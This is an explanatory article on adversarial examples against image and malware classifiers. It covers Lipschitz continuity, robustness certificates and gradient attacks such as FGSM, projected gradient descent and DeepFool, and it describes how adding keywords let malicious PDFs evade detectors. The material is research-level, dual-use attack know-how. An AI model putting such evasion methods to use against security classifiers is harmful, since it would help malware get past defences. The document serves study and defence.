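# Continuity in neural networks, adversarial images and the guarantees of control theory

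## Images, classifiers and the first adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "cat" or "school bus". For more than a decade, the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on a large collection of labelled pictures. They do very well on ordinary photographs, but for many trained networks a computer can find a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice and yet makes the network return a different category. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Networks that classify sound have the same weakness, and the change can be inaudible.

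Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems such as aircraft, chemical reactors and home heating. Before switching a system on, control engineers usually want proof that a small disturbance will have only a small effect. Ordinary training provides no useful proof of this for a neural network, and researchers have since tried to supply one with tools from control theory. Whether those tools apply depends on exactly what a network computes.

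### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel holds three numbers for the brightness of its red, green and blue parts, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. All these numbers can be written as one long list, called a vector. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, gives 150,528. The picture is then a point in a space with that many dimensions, and altering the picture moves the point. Many papers divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one step of brightness about 0.004.

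The simplest classifiers use weighted sums to turn this vector into a label. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through a toy example with three classes (cat, dog and ship) and an image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the bias is 3.2, so the score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The weights and biases of the other classes give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship". The classifier picks the class with the largest score, which here is "dog".

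Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function σ(w·x + b), which takes a weighted sum of the inputs x with weights w, adds a bias b, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. A popular choice of σ, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces one number per class. Without a nonlinear σ, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so depth would add nothing. The network is therefore a composition of fairly simple functions.

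This description involves two functions. The score function maps a picture to a list of class scores, which change gradually as the picture changes. The label map takes a picture to the name of the class with the highest score, so its output can switch from "dog" to "ship" with no value in between. The decision boundary separates regions of pictures that receive different labels, and consists of the pictures at which two classes tie for the highest score. Much confusion about whether networks are "continuous" comes from failing to distinguish the score function from the label map.

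Much of what follows relies on the gradient of a score. At a given picture, the gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. In the toy case, the gradient of the dog score is the list of weights, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, for every picture. In a deep network the entries differ from picture to picture, but a computer can calculate all of them in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same calculation to work out how to change the weights, while an attacker uses it to work out how to change the picture. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who takes a picture of an airplane, tests which direction in picture space raises the probability of "cat", and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

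### The size of a change

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured, and the two most common measures are the L2 and L-infinity sizes. The L2 size is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly. Raising all 3,072 numbers of a small colour picture by one brightness step gives an L-infinity size of 1 but an L2 size of about 55, the square root of 3,072. Raising one number by 55 steps and leaving the rest alone gives 55 on both measures.

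Neither measure matches what people see. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, and leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s, the closest two images of different digits by L2 are a 4 and a 9 that lie 2.83 apart. Random speckle of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 farther than that, by 4.8, yet the result is still a 4. L-infinity gets this case right, since the speckle measures 0.3 and any two different digits are at least 0.76 apart. This argument is about handwritten digits, and Goodfellow says that the choice of measure depends on the application. For malicious software, for instance, the natural question is which changes to the code preserve its function.

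### The vocabulary of control

In a car that keeps itself in its lane, control engineers call the car the plant, meaning the thing they want to steer, and the program that turns the wheel the controller. The state is the set of numbers that, together with future steering, determines how the car will move: its position across the lane, its heading and its speed. A camera measures the position, the controller compares it with the middle of the lane and turns the wheel, the car moves, and the camera measures again. Sending the measurements back to the controller is called feedback, and it joins the plant and controller in a closed loop. Mislabeling a photograph is a single error, but a wrong measurement in the loop moves the car, which changes the next picture.

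### Evading a filter

Spammers were the first to exploit the differences between how a classifier and a person read the same input, and the first systematic studies were of spam filters. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable. A linear filter is the toy classifier above with word counts in place of pixels, so an attacker can start with the words that have the largest weights.

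For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one such classifier. Biggio and Roli argue that the low rate reflected a weak attack, suited to linear filters, rather than a robust classifier. A better attack was available that used the gradient, which shows which features to change even when the function is complicated.

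In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, treated evasion as a minimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their classifier computes a continuous score and labels a file malicious if the score is zero or higher. The attacking program starts from a malicious file and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the score. If a step goes beyond a set distance from the original, the program moves the file back to that limit. The attack doesn't change the training data or the classifier.

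They first tried this on MNIST, against a linear support vector machine (an older kind of classifier, which places its boundary so as to leave the widest gap between two classes). The program turned a correctly classified "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7", though to a person it only weakly resembled a 7. They then tested 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so they allowed the program only to add keywords. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past the linear support vector machine almost every time. Attacks designed against a substitute classifier, trained on just 100 files labelled by the real one, worked nearly as well.

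Neural networks seemed to resist the attack better, largely because the first search was weak. Their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the program had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones, the search could continue and evasion rates rose.

### The smallest change that makes an ostrich

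Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and colleagues made the second discovery while trying to understand what deep networks learn from pictures, not while studying security. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change that would move an image into another class, and expected it to be meaningful, such as a different background or an altered shape. The changes they found were almost invisible. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy dates the finding to 2011 and admits that he set it aside for almost two years. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, cites a 2012 e-mail as the earliest written record of the finding and regards the two discoveries as concurrent. The paper went online in late 2013, some months after Biggio and colleagues published theirs. It drew far more attention,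 and in 2024 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

Given a picture x and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest L2 size such that the network gives x + r that label, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimised a sum of two terms, one for the size of r and one for how far the network was from giving the chosen label, and adjusted the balance between them until a small r changed the label. A smaller change may exist, so the size of the r they found is an upper bound on the distance from x to the nearest picture with the chosen label.

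For photographs, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, with "ostrich" as the wrong label. AlexNet classified all 64 altered images as ostriches. The average root-mean-square distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value on a 0 to 1 scale, or less than two steps of brightness on the 0 to 255 scale. Across the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 picture, this gives an L2 size of about 2.5. That is a little less than the distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9, but spread over nearly two hundred times as many values.

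On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. The program kept searching until it had a wrong answer, so the small size of the changes matters more than the 0% itself. The paper compared them with Gaussian noise, independent random values from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. With this noise, the network still labelled 51% of the digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Noise some sixteen times larger did less harm, so the damage must come from the direction of the change.

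### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples are accidents of a network's random starting weights by feeding examples made for one network to others. Networks with different numbers of neurons, or with different limits on their weights, mislabelled a fair share of them. In a harder test, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained networks on each, so the two groups shared no training pictures. Examples made for a network from the first half fooled one from the second half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. But when they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. The second network had a boundary in roughly the same direction, but somewhat farther away.

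Later work made transfer far more reliable. In results that Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues (2016) built each adversarial photograph to fool four networks at once, then tested it on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they held out. This required larger changes, averaging about 17 brightness steps per pixel value, roughly ten times those in the ostrich examples. Adversarial examples also transfer between quite different kinds of classifier, such as support vector machines and decision trees, so a quirk of deep networks is unlikely to explain them.

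Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks learn mappings from input to output that are "fairly discontinuous". Mathematically, a function is discontinuous at a point if its output jumps there however small the change in the input. A change of 0.0065 per pixel is small but not arbitrarily small, so it doesn't establish discontinuity in this sense. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, instead has a heading over these experiments saying that the learned classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", which defines closeness between images by how similar they look to people.

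## What "discontinuous" means for a classifier

A function is continuous at a point x if for every positive tolerance ε on the output there is a positive distance δ such that all inputs within δ of x give outputs within ε of the output at x. The distance δ can be arbitrarily small. For example, a function of one number might equal 0 for inputs up to 1, rise in a straight line to 1 over the next billionth, and stay there. It is continuous, although most instruments would record a jump. Continuity therefore doesn't limit how much the output can change when the input changes by a particular amount, such as one step of brightness.

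The score functions of standard networks are continuous. A weighted sum changes gradually with its inputs, ReLU has a kink at zero but no gap, and feeding one continuous function into another gives a continuous function. Softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and are read as probabilities, is continuous too. The phrase "fairly discontinuous", from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), therefore can't be strictly true of the scores. The paper's own formal set-up uses a classifier that returns labels and assumes that the accompanying loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is continuous.

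### Blending a cat into a dog

Mathematicians usually set the distance between two labels to 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Continuity must hold for every positive tolerance, including one half, so the label map is continuous at an image only if all sufficiently close images have the same label.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, both the same size. Blend them pixel by pixel, taking a share 1 − t of the cat and a share t of the dog, and let t rise from 0 to 1. Let T be the largest number such that every blend before T has the label "cat". Arbitrarily close to T there are blends with the label "cat" and blends with some other label, so the label map jumps at T. Blending more gradually doesn't remove the jump, since t already passes through every value from 0 to 1. The scores, however, change continuously, and the gap between the score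 for "cat" and the highest other score reaches zero at T.

This argument applies to any classifier, not just neural networks. A person who had to answer "cat" or "dog" to every blend would also have to switch somewhere. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a classifier defined on a whole box of possible images is continuous if and only if it gives every image the same label. The box is all one piece, and a continuous classifier with two or more labels would split it into separate pieces with no boundary between them, which is impossible. In the standard theory of computing with real numbers, no classifier with two or more labels is computable either, because a program that receives pixel values as endless decimals may read any number of digits near a tie without learning which class is ahead.

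*Persistent Classification* (2024) handles ties by letting the step from scores to labels return a set of labels. The set has one label for most images and two or more for images on the decision boundary. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, an image is on the boundary only when each class has probability one half.

Every function on stored images is continuous in the strict sense, because 256 brightness levels allow only finitely many pictures, each a small distance from its neighbours. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) similarly notes that even a continuous function changes in steps on a computer with limited resolution, so one can observe only how large the steps are. Theorists therefore treat pixel values as real numbers and study the size of the changes.

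The complaint about adversarial examples is that the classifier's jumps lie so close to ordinary images, and that its scores fall so steeply on the way to them. The complaint can't be that it jumps at all, since every useful classifier does.

### Slope, margin and distance

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function can get. It is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs, the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz used the condition that such a number exists to guarantee that a differential equation has exactly one solution, because continuity alone does not guarantee this.

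Having a finite L is a stronger property than continuity. The square root is continuous but has no finite L, because moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows without limit closer to zero. The function x² is also continuous, and it has a finite L on every bounded interval but not on the whole line. Brau and colleagues observe that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite L, so the value of L is what matters. They also point out that a label map with more than one label can't be Lipschitz, since it isn't continuous. Engineers who speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" mean that its score function is Lipschitz.

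A local Lipschitz constant uses the same definition but compares only inputs within some distance R of a given image. It can't exceed the global constant and is often much smaller, because the steepest part of the score function may be far from any photograph. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) identifies the Lipschitz constant of a single smooth score with the greatest length of its gradient in the region.

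Two further quantities describe a single image. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, measured in score. The robust radius is the distance to the nearest image with a different label, measured in pixel values. They are easy to confuse because both seem to express how safe a label is, but a large margin can shrink to zero within a tiny distance if the scores change steeply. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) work with the robust radius without using the scores. They treat classifiers as discontinuous functions from the start and measure their stability by the average distance from an image to the decision boundary.

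### From margin to certificate

The robust radius of a large network is hard to compute, but computing the margin takes one run of the network, and a known Lipschitz constant turns the margin into a proved lower bound on the radius. Let the scores have L2 Lipschitz constant L, and let class A have the highest score at image x, with margin m. Let r be a change added to the image, with L2 size |r|.

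The list of scores changes by some list d, whose L2 size is at most L|r|. Take any rival class B. The lead of A over B changes by d_A − d_B, where d_A and d_B are the changes in their two scores. For any two numbers,

(d_A − d_B)² + (d_A + d_B)² = 2(d_A² + d_B²),

so (d_A − d_B)² is at most 2(d_A² + d_B²), which is at most twice the square of the size of d. Hence the lead changes by at most √2 L|r|. It was at least m to begin with, so it remains positive as long as

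|r| < m / (√2 L).

This holds for every rival B, so A still has the highest score. In the worst case, A's score falls by as much as B's rises, and no other score changes.

Some texts use 2 instead of √2. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give the radius m/(2L) because they bound each score separately. A's score can fall by at most L|r| and B's can rise by at most L|r|, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L|r|. Both bounds are correct, but the scores can't reach them together. If both scores moved by L|r|, the list of scores would move by √2 L|r|, more than the Lipschitz constant allows. Using √2 makes the certified radius 41% larger, and the guarantee still holds.

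The factor depends on how one measures change. Luo and colleagues prove a general version in which the factor is √2 for L2 and 2 for L-infinity, because under L-infinity two scores can both move by the full amount. A two-class classifier with a single score, whose sign gives the label, needs no factor. Petersen and Zech show that for such a classifier, a score of size s rules out adversarial changes smaller than s/L.

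The toy classifier from the Stanford course is small enough to check by hand. Its margin, the lead of "dog" over "ship", was 377.15. The weights for "ship" are 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3, so they differ from those for "dog" by 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3. The L2 norm of these differences is 2.66, so the lead shrinks by at most 2.66 per unit of distance, and the nearest tie is 142 brightness steps away (if pixel values may go below zero). The tie with "cat" is slightly farther away. The Lipschitz constant L of the three scores together is about 2.90, so the certificate, the margin divided by √2 L, is 92. Using 2 instead of √2 gives 65. Both are valid lower bounds on the true robust radius of 142. Even with the exact L, the certificate is smaller than the true radius because it allows for a worst-case pair of scores that this classifier doesn't have.

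A certificate guarantees only that the network will give every nearby picture the same label, which may be wrong. A network that confidently calls a cat a ship can be certified to call every nearby picture a ship too. Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for its distance to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny, which would make the classifier easy to fool.

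### Why "1-Lipschitz" alone means little

Dividing every score of a network by the network's Lipschitz constant L gives a new score function with Lipschitz constant 1. Division by a positive number doesn't change which score is largest, so every image keeps its label and the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. The softmax probabilities do change, because shrinking the scores brings them closer together.

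| Quantity | What it describes | Effect of dividing all scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, global or local | steepness of the scores | falls to a tenth |
| Margin | lead of the winning class at one image | falls to a tenth |
| Robust radius | distance from one image to a different label | none |
| Certificate m/(√2 L) | proved lower bound on the robust radius | none |

Only the ratio of margin to slope matters, so a network's robustness cannot be judged from a small Lipschitz constant or large margins alone.

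*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves a stronger result for two classes. If the classes are closed sets, so that no image belongs to the edge of both, then some score function with Lipschitz constant 1 has the right sign on every image. The score can be the distance to a boundary between the classes, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance has slope 1 wherever its slope is defined, however crinkled the boundary is, and the paper's trained examples include boundaries that are almost fractal. The constraint limits how steep the scores are but not the shape of the boundary, so a network with Lipschitz constant 1 can have boundaries extremely close to ordinary images, where its margins will be small.

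If a single score equals the distance to the boundary, the certificate equals the robust radius, so it can't be improved. Any other score with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same boundary can't exceed that distance, and its certificate is too low wherever the score grows more slowly than the distance.

### AlexNet's bound and a measured slope

Szegedy and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, the network that had classified their altered images as ostriches. A layer's bias cancels when two inputs are compared, and ReLU never increases a difference, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers.

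The bounds of successive layers multiply. If the first layer enlarges differences at most 2.75 times and the second at most 10 times, together they enlarge them at most 27.5 times. Multiplying the bounds for all eight layers gives about 793,000. That figure leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale values and have a separate factor that depends on their settings. The pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, have a factor of 1, so they don't change the result.

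Suppose that AlexNet labels a photograph with a margin of 10. The certificate is 10/(1.414 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record is one brightness step in a single value. That change has an L2 size of about 0.004, more than 400 times the certificate, so the certificate is correct but covers no change that the file could record.

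A bound of 793,000 means that AlexNet's scores can't be steeper than this, but they may be far less steep, so the bound doesn't prove AlexNet fragile. Szegedy and colleagues note that large bounds don't automatically translate into adversarial examples, while small ones guarantee that there are none. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the constant of the whole network, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and the product is 100. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Methods that account for this, some of them based on semidefinite programming, give tighter bounds.

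Researchers proved AlexNet fragile by finding actual adversarial examples. The ostrich changes had an average L2 size of about 2.5, which is an upper bound on a typical robust radius, whereas the certificate is a lower bound about 280,000 times smaller. The Lipschitz calculation alone can't show where the true radius lies between them. Von Berg and colleagues found something similar when they compared networks. Average distance to the boundary correlated with accuracy on new images, while traditional measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative.

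A local Lipschitz constant can narrow the gap, but only inside the ball where it holds. Petersen and Zech prove a version for two classes and L-infinity changes. For L2 changes and many classes, the same reasoning gives a certificate equal to the smaller of R and m/(√2 L_R), where m is the margin and L_R is the constant within distance R of the image. Suppose m is 10. If L_R is 50 for R = 0.1, the formula gives 0.14, but the constant holds only up to 0.1, so the certificate is 0.1. If L_R rises to 80 for R = 0.2, the formula gives 0.09, so the larger ball yields a smaller certificate. One therefore has to try several values of R and keep the largest certificate.

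Finding L_R is hard. Luo and colleagues describe methods that compute it exactly for ReLU networks, but these work only for small networks. Other methods estimate it from the gradients at sampled points, which scales better but doesn't guarantee that the resulting radius is safe. If the sample misses the steepest point, the estimate can be too small, and dividing by it then gives too large a radius.

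Brau and colleagues measured how the margin falls around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They compared ResNet-56, an ordinary network with 56 layers, with a network built to have Lipschitz constant 1, moving the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. Since the margin can't fall faster than √2 L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, L must be at least 103. This lower bound does show fragility, because it comes from a real path to the boundary.

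The other network has a certificate of about 0.24 for the same image, so its margin must be about 0.34, thirty times smaller than ResNet-56's. Yet ResNet-56's robust radius is at most 0.07 and the other network's is at least 0.24, so the other network's radius is at least three times larger. Both distances are very small by human standards. If all 3,072 pixel values changed equally, a distance of 0.07 would change each value by about a third of a brightness step, and 0.24 by slightly more than one step.

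### Are adversarial examples dense?

Szegedy and colleagues offered a guess at how a network can do so well on new images and yet be so close to an error at nearly all of them. Adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, so that they almost never turn up in a test set, and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. The rational numbers, or fractions, have both properties. A number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being a fraction, but every interval, however short, contains fractions.

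In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into an explicit classifier, meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. Its accuracy on randomly drawn numbers is 100%, yet every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin asked how a deep network would come to compute such a strange rule.

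Taken literally, the conjecture can't be true of a network with continuous scores. If an image has a positive margin, small enough changes in its scores don't change its label. By continuity, there is a distance δ within which the scores change by no more than that, so every image within δ has the same label. If the images with a different label were dense, at least one would lie within δ. In the classifier for positive and negative numbers, a continuous score would have to be at least zero at the positive irrationals and at most zero at the positive rationals. Since there are rationals arbitrarily close to every irrational, and irrationals arbitrarily close to every rational, the score would be zero everywhere, with no margin at any point.

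The same argument applies to the adversarial example itself. If the network gives it a wrong label with a positive margin, then a ball of images around it gets the same wrong label, so adversarial examples of this sort are never isolated points. Experiments support this. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that Gu and Rigazio measured the supposed pockets and found them relatively large in volume and locally continuous, and that later work rejected small regions in favour of large, high-dimensional ones. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also treats the discovery that adversarial examples are not isolated points as weakening the analogy.

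Continuity refutes the strict conjecture but doesn't determine δ, which may be 0.000009 or 0.07. The looser claim is that nearly every test image has an adversarial example at a distance too small to see. This is a claim about the size of that distance, and the ostrich experiments support it.

### When a small change should not matter

Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to tolerate small changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

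- A picture shows a cat, and the classifier labels it "cat".
- A sufficiently small change never turns a picture of one kind of object into a picture of another.
- So the slightly altered picture also shows a cat.
- A classifier should give the label "cat" to every picture that shows a cat.
- So it should give that label to the altered picture.

The premise that small changes never alter an image's category is false if it covers all images. Suppose that no change of L2 size 0.1 or less alters the category, and that a cat photograph and a dog photograph lie 15 apart. Then 150 such steps can blend the cat photograph into the dog photograph without changing the category, so the dog photograph would have to show a cat. This is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Either the category changes sharply somewhere, or some blends have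 no correct category.

The second option is more plausible, and good definitions allow for it. Petersen and Zech compare the trained classifier with a "ground truth", the label a human would give, which includes an extra label for irrelevant or nonsensical input. An altered picture counts as an adversarial example only if it lies within a set distance of the original, a human would put both in the same meaningful category, and the classifier is right about the original and wrong about the altered one. A change of label between meaningless blends doesn't meet this definition, so a classifier could have all its jumps there and no adversarial examples.

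Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, object on similar grounds to proofs that assume every input has a correct class, since a blank image would then need one. Some digits can be read as either 1 or 7, and a classifier should be uncertain about these. They call a small change adversarial only if the classifier gives high probability to its answers both before and after the change. They prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it has every transformation that preserves the category built in and reports low confidence far from its training data. The requirement about transformations rules out a trivial solution, a model that can't be fooled because it rejects everything except exact copies of its training images.

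The networks that labeled altered photographs as ostriches were still wrong. Their adversarial examples start from clear photographs, and people see the same object before and after the change. The premise about small changes is therefore true for these images, and the conclusion follows.

Tanay and Griffin describe a classifier whose label jumps where a person would put the boundary. They made pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine, trained on 5,000 pictures from each class, learned to ignore the noise and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. Moving a picture along the gradient to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. This changes each of the 5,000 pixels in that half by about 0.5, an L2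 distance of about 35.

Real categories can be much closer together, which limits how much stability we should ask of a classifier. The closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's MNIST example are 2.83 apart. A classifier that labels both correctly must switch labels somewhere on the line between them, so their robust radii can't add up to more than 2.83. If both had a certified radius of 1.5, at least one of the labels would be wrong.

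## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a different label

The changes that got photographs labeled "ostrich" averaged less than two brightness steps per pixel value. Changes this small can alter a label because a score is the sum of thousands of contributions, and an attacker can make them all shift the score in the same direction.

If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, and an attacker changes the pixels by r₁, r₂ and so on, the score changes by w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. When each pixel can change by at most ε, each term is largest if the change has size ε and the same sign as its weight, which makes the term ε times the absolute weight. The most the score can change is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

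If every change still has size ε but its sign is random, each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average shift is zero. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the shift has a standard deviation of ε times the Euclidean length of w.

If a picture has 3,072 values, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 8/255 (eight brightness steps), the worst shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The length of w is 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.55, so a typical random shift is about 0.017. The ratio of the worst shift to the typical one is √3,072, or about 55, although the two changes have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes and differ only in their signs. Random signs would produce a tenth of the worst shift or more only about once in 65 million tries. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, and if a single weight dominates, chosen and random signs produce shifts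 of about the same size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this argument against the common guess that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than one brightness step, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. But their combined effect grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel (the L-infinity size) stays the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still calls this calculation the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples aren't just numerical accidents.

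A large shift in the classifier's score changes the label only if it exceeds the margin, and the changed image is adversarial only if its true category stays the same. Petersen and Zech show that, when the classifier and the true rule are both linear, an adversarial example exists if the image is farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they changed every pixel value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction worst for the classifier, the error rate rose to 99%. People can see a change of 0.25, but they still read the digits easily because nearly all pixels in these MNIST images are either ink or blank.

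### One step, then many

If a deep network is smooth, its score is close to linear over a short enough distance. For a small change r, the score at x + r is roughly the score at x plus the gradient times r, so the gradient plays the role that w plays in a weighted sum. The fast gradient sign method uses this approximation. It computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times those signs to the picture. The attack takes one backward pass through the network.

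Changing each value of a photograph by about one brightness step was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method fooled a maxout network (whose neurons return the largest of several weighted sums) on 89.4% of digits when ε, the size of the change to each pixel, was 0.25. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

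Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave almost linearly because their designers chose ReLU and similar functions to make training easy. When they changed an image of a "4" by increasing amounts ε in the attack direction, the ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the image stayed mislabelled over a wide range of ε. They also attacked a network of radial basis functions, whose neurons respond only near a stored template. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and deeper versions trained to resist attack had high error on the training set.

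The tangent approximates the loss less accurately as ε grows, so the projected gradient attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each step moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search usually starts at a random point within the limits.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much extra attack steps matter. They used a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on attacked images to make it harder to fool, and limited changes to eight brightness levels per pixel. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its robustness by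 about ten points. Another attack might lower the figure further, so robust accuracy measured by attacks is always an upper estimate.

To check whether the search was missing much worse changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the altered images were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. So the small box around a picture contains many separate adversarial examples that are about equally damaging. They conjecture that no other method relying on gradients will find much worse ones. The result is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't rule out an isolated, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

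### DeepFool's estimate of the distance

Both methods fix the size of the change and try to increase the network's error as much as possible. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and so estimates the robust radius.

For a linear classifier, the L2 distance to a tie with a rival class is exactly the score lead over that rival divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. In the toy classifier with four pixels, this distance is 142 brightness steps for "ship", as before, and 149 for "cat", so DeepFool would move the image toward "ship".

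If the attacker measures changes by L-infinity, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences. The distances are then about 79 steps for "ship" and 75 for "cat", so "cat" is now the nearest wrong label. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, derives the best change for a whole family of measures. The best change alters every pixel equally under L-infinity, follows the gradient under L2, and goes entirely into the pixel with the largest gradient when the sum of all the changes is limited.

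For a deep network, DeepFool replaces each score with its tangent, a linear approximation, and moves to the nearest point where another label's approximate score ties with the current one's. It then computes new tangents and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to push the picture across the boundary. Each move is the best one for the current approximation, but the moves together may not be the shortest route to a different label, so the size of the total change is only an upper bound on the robust radius.

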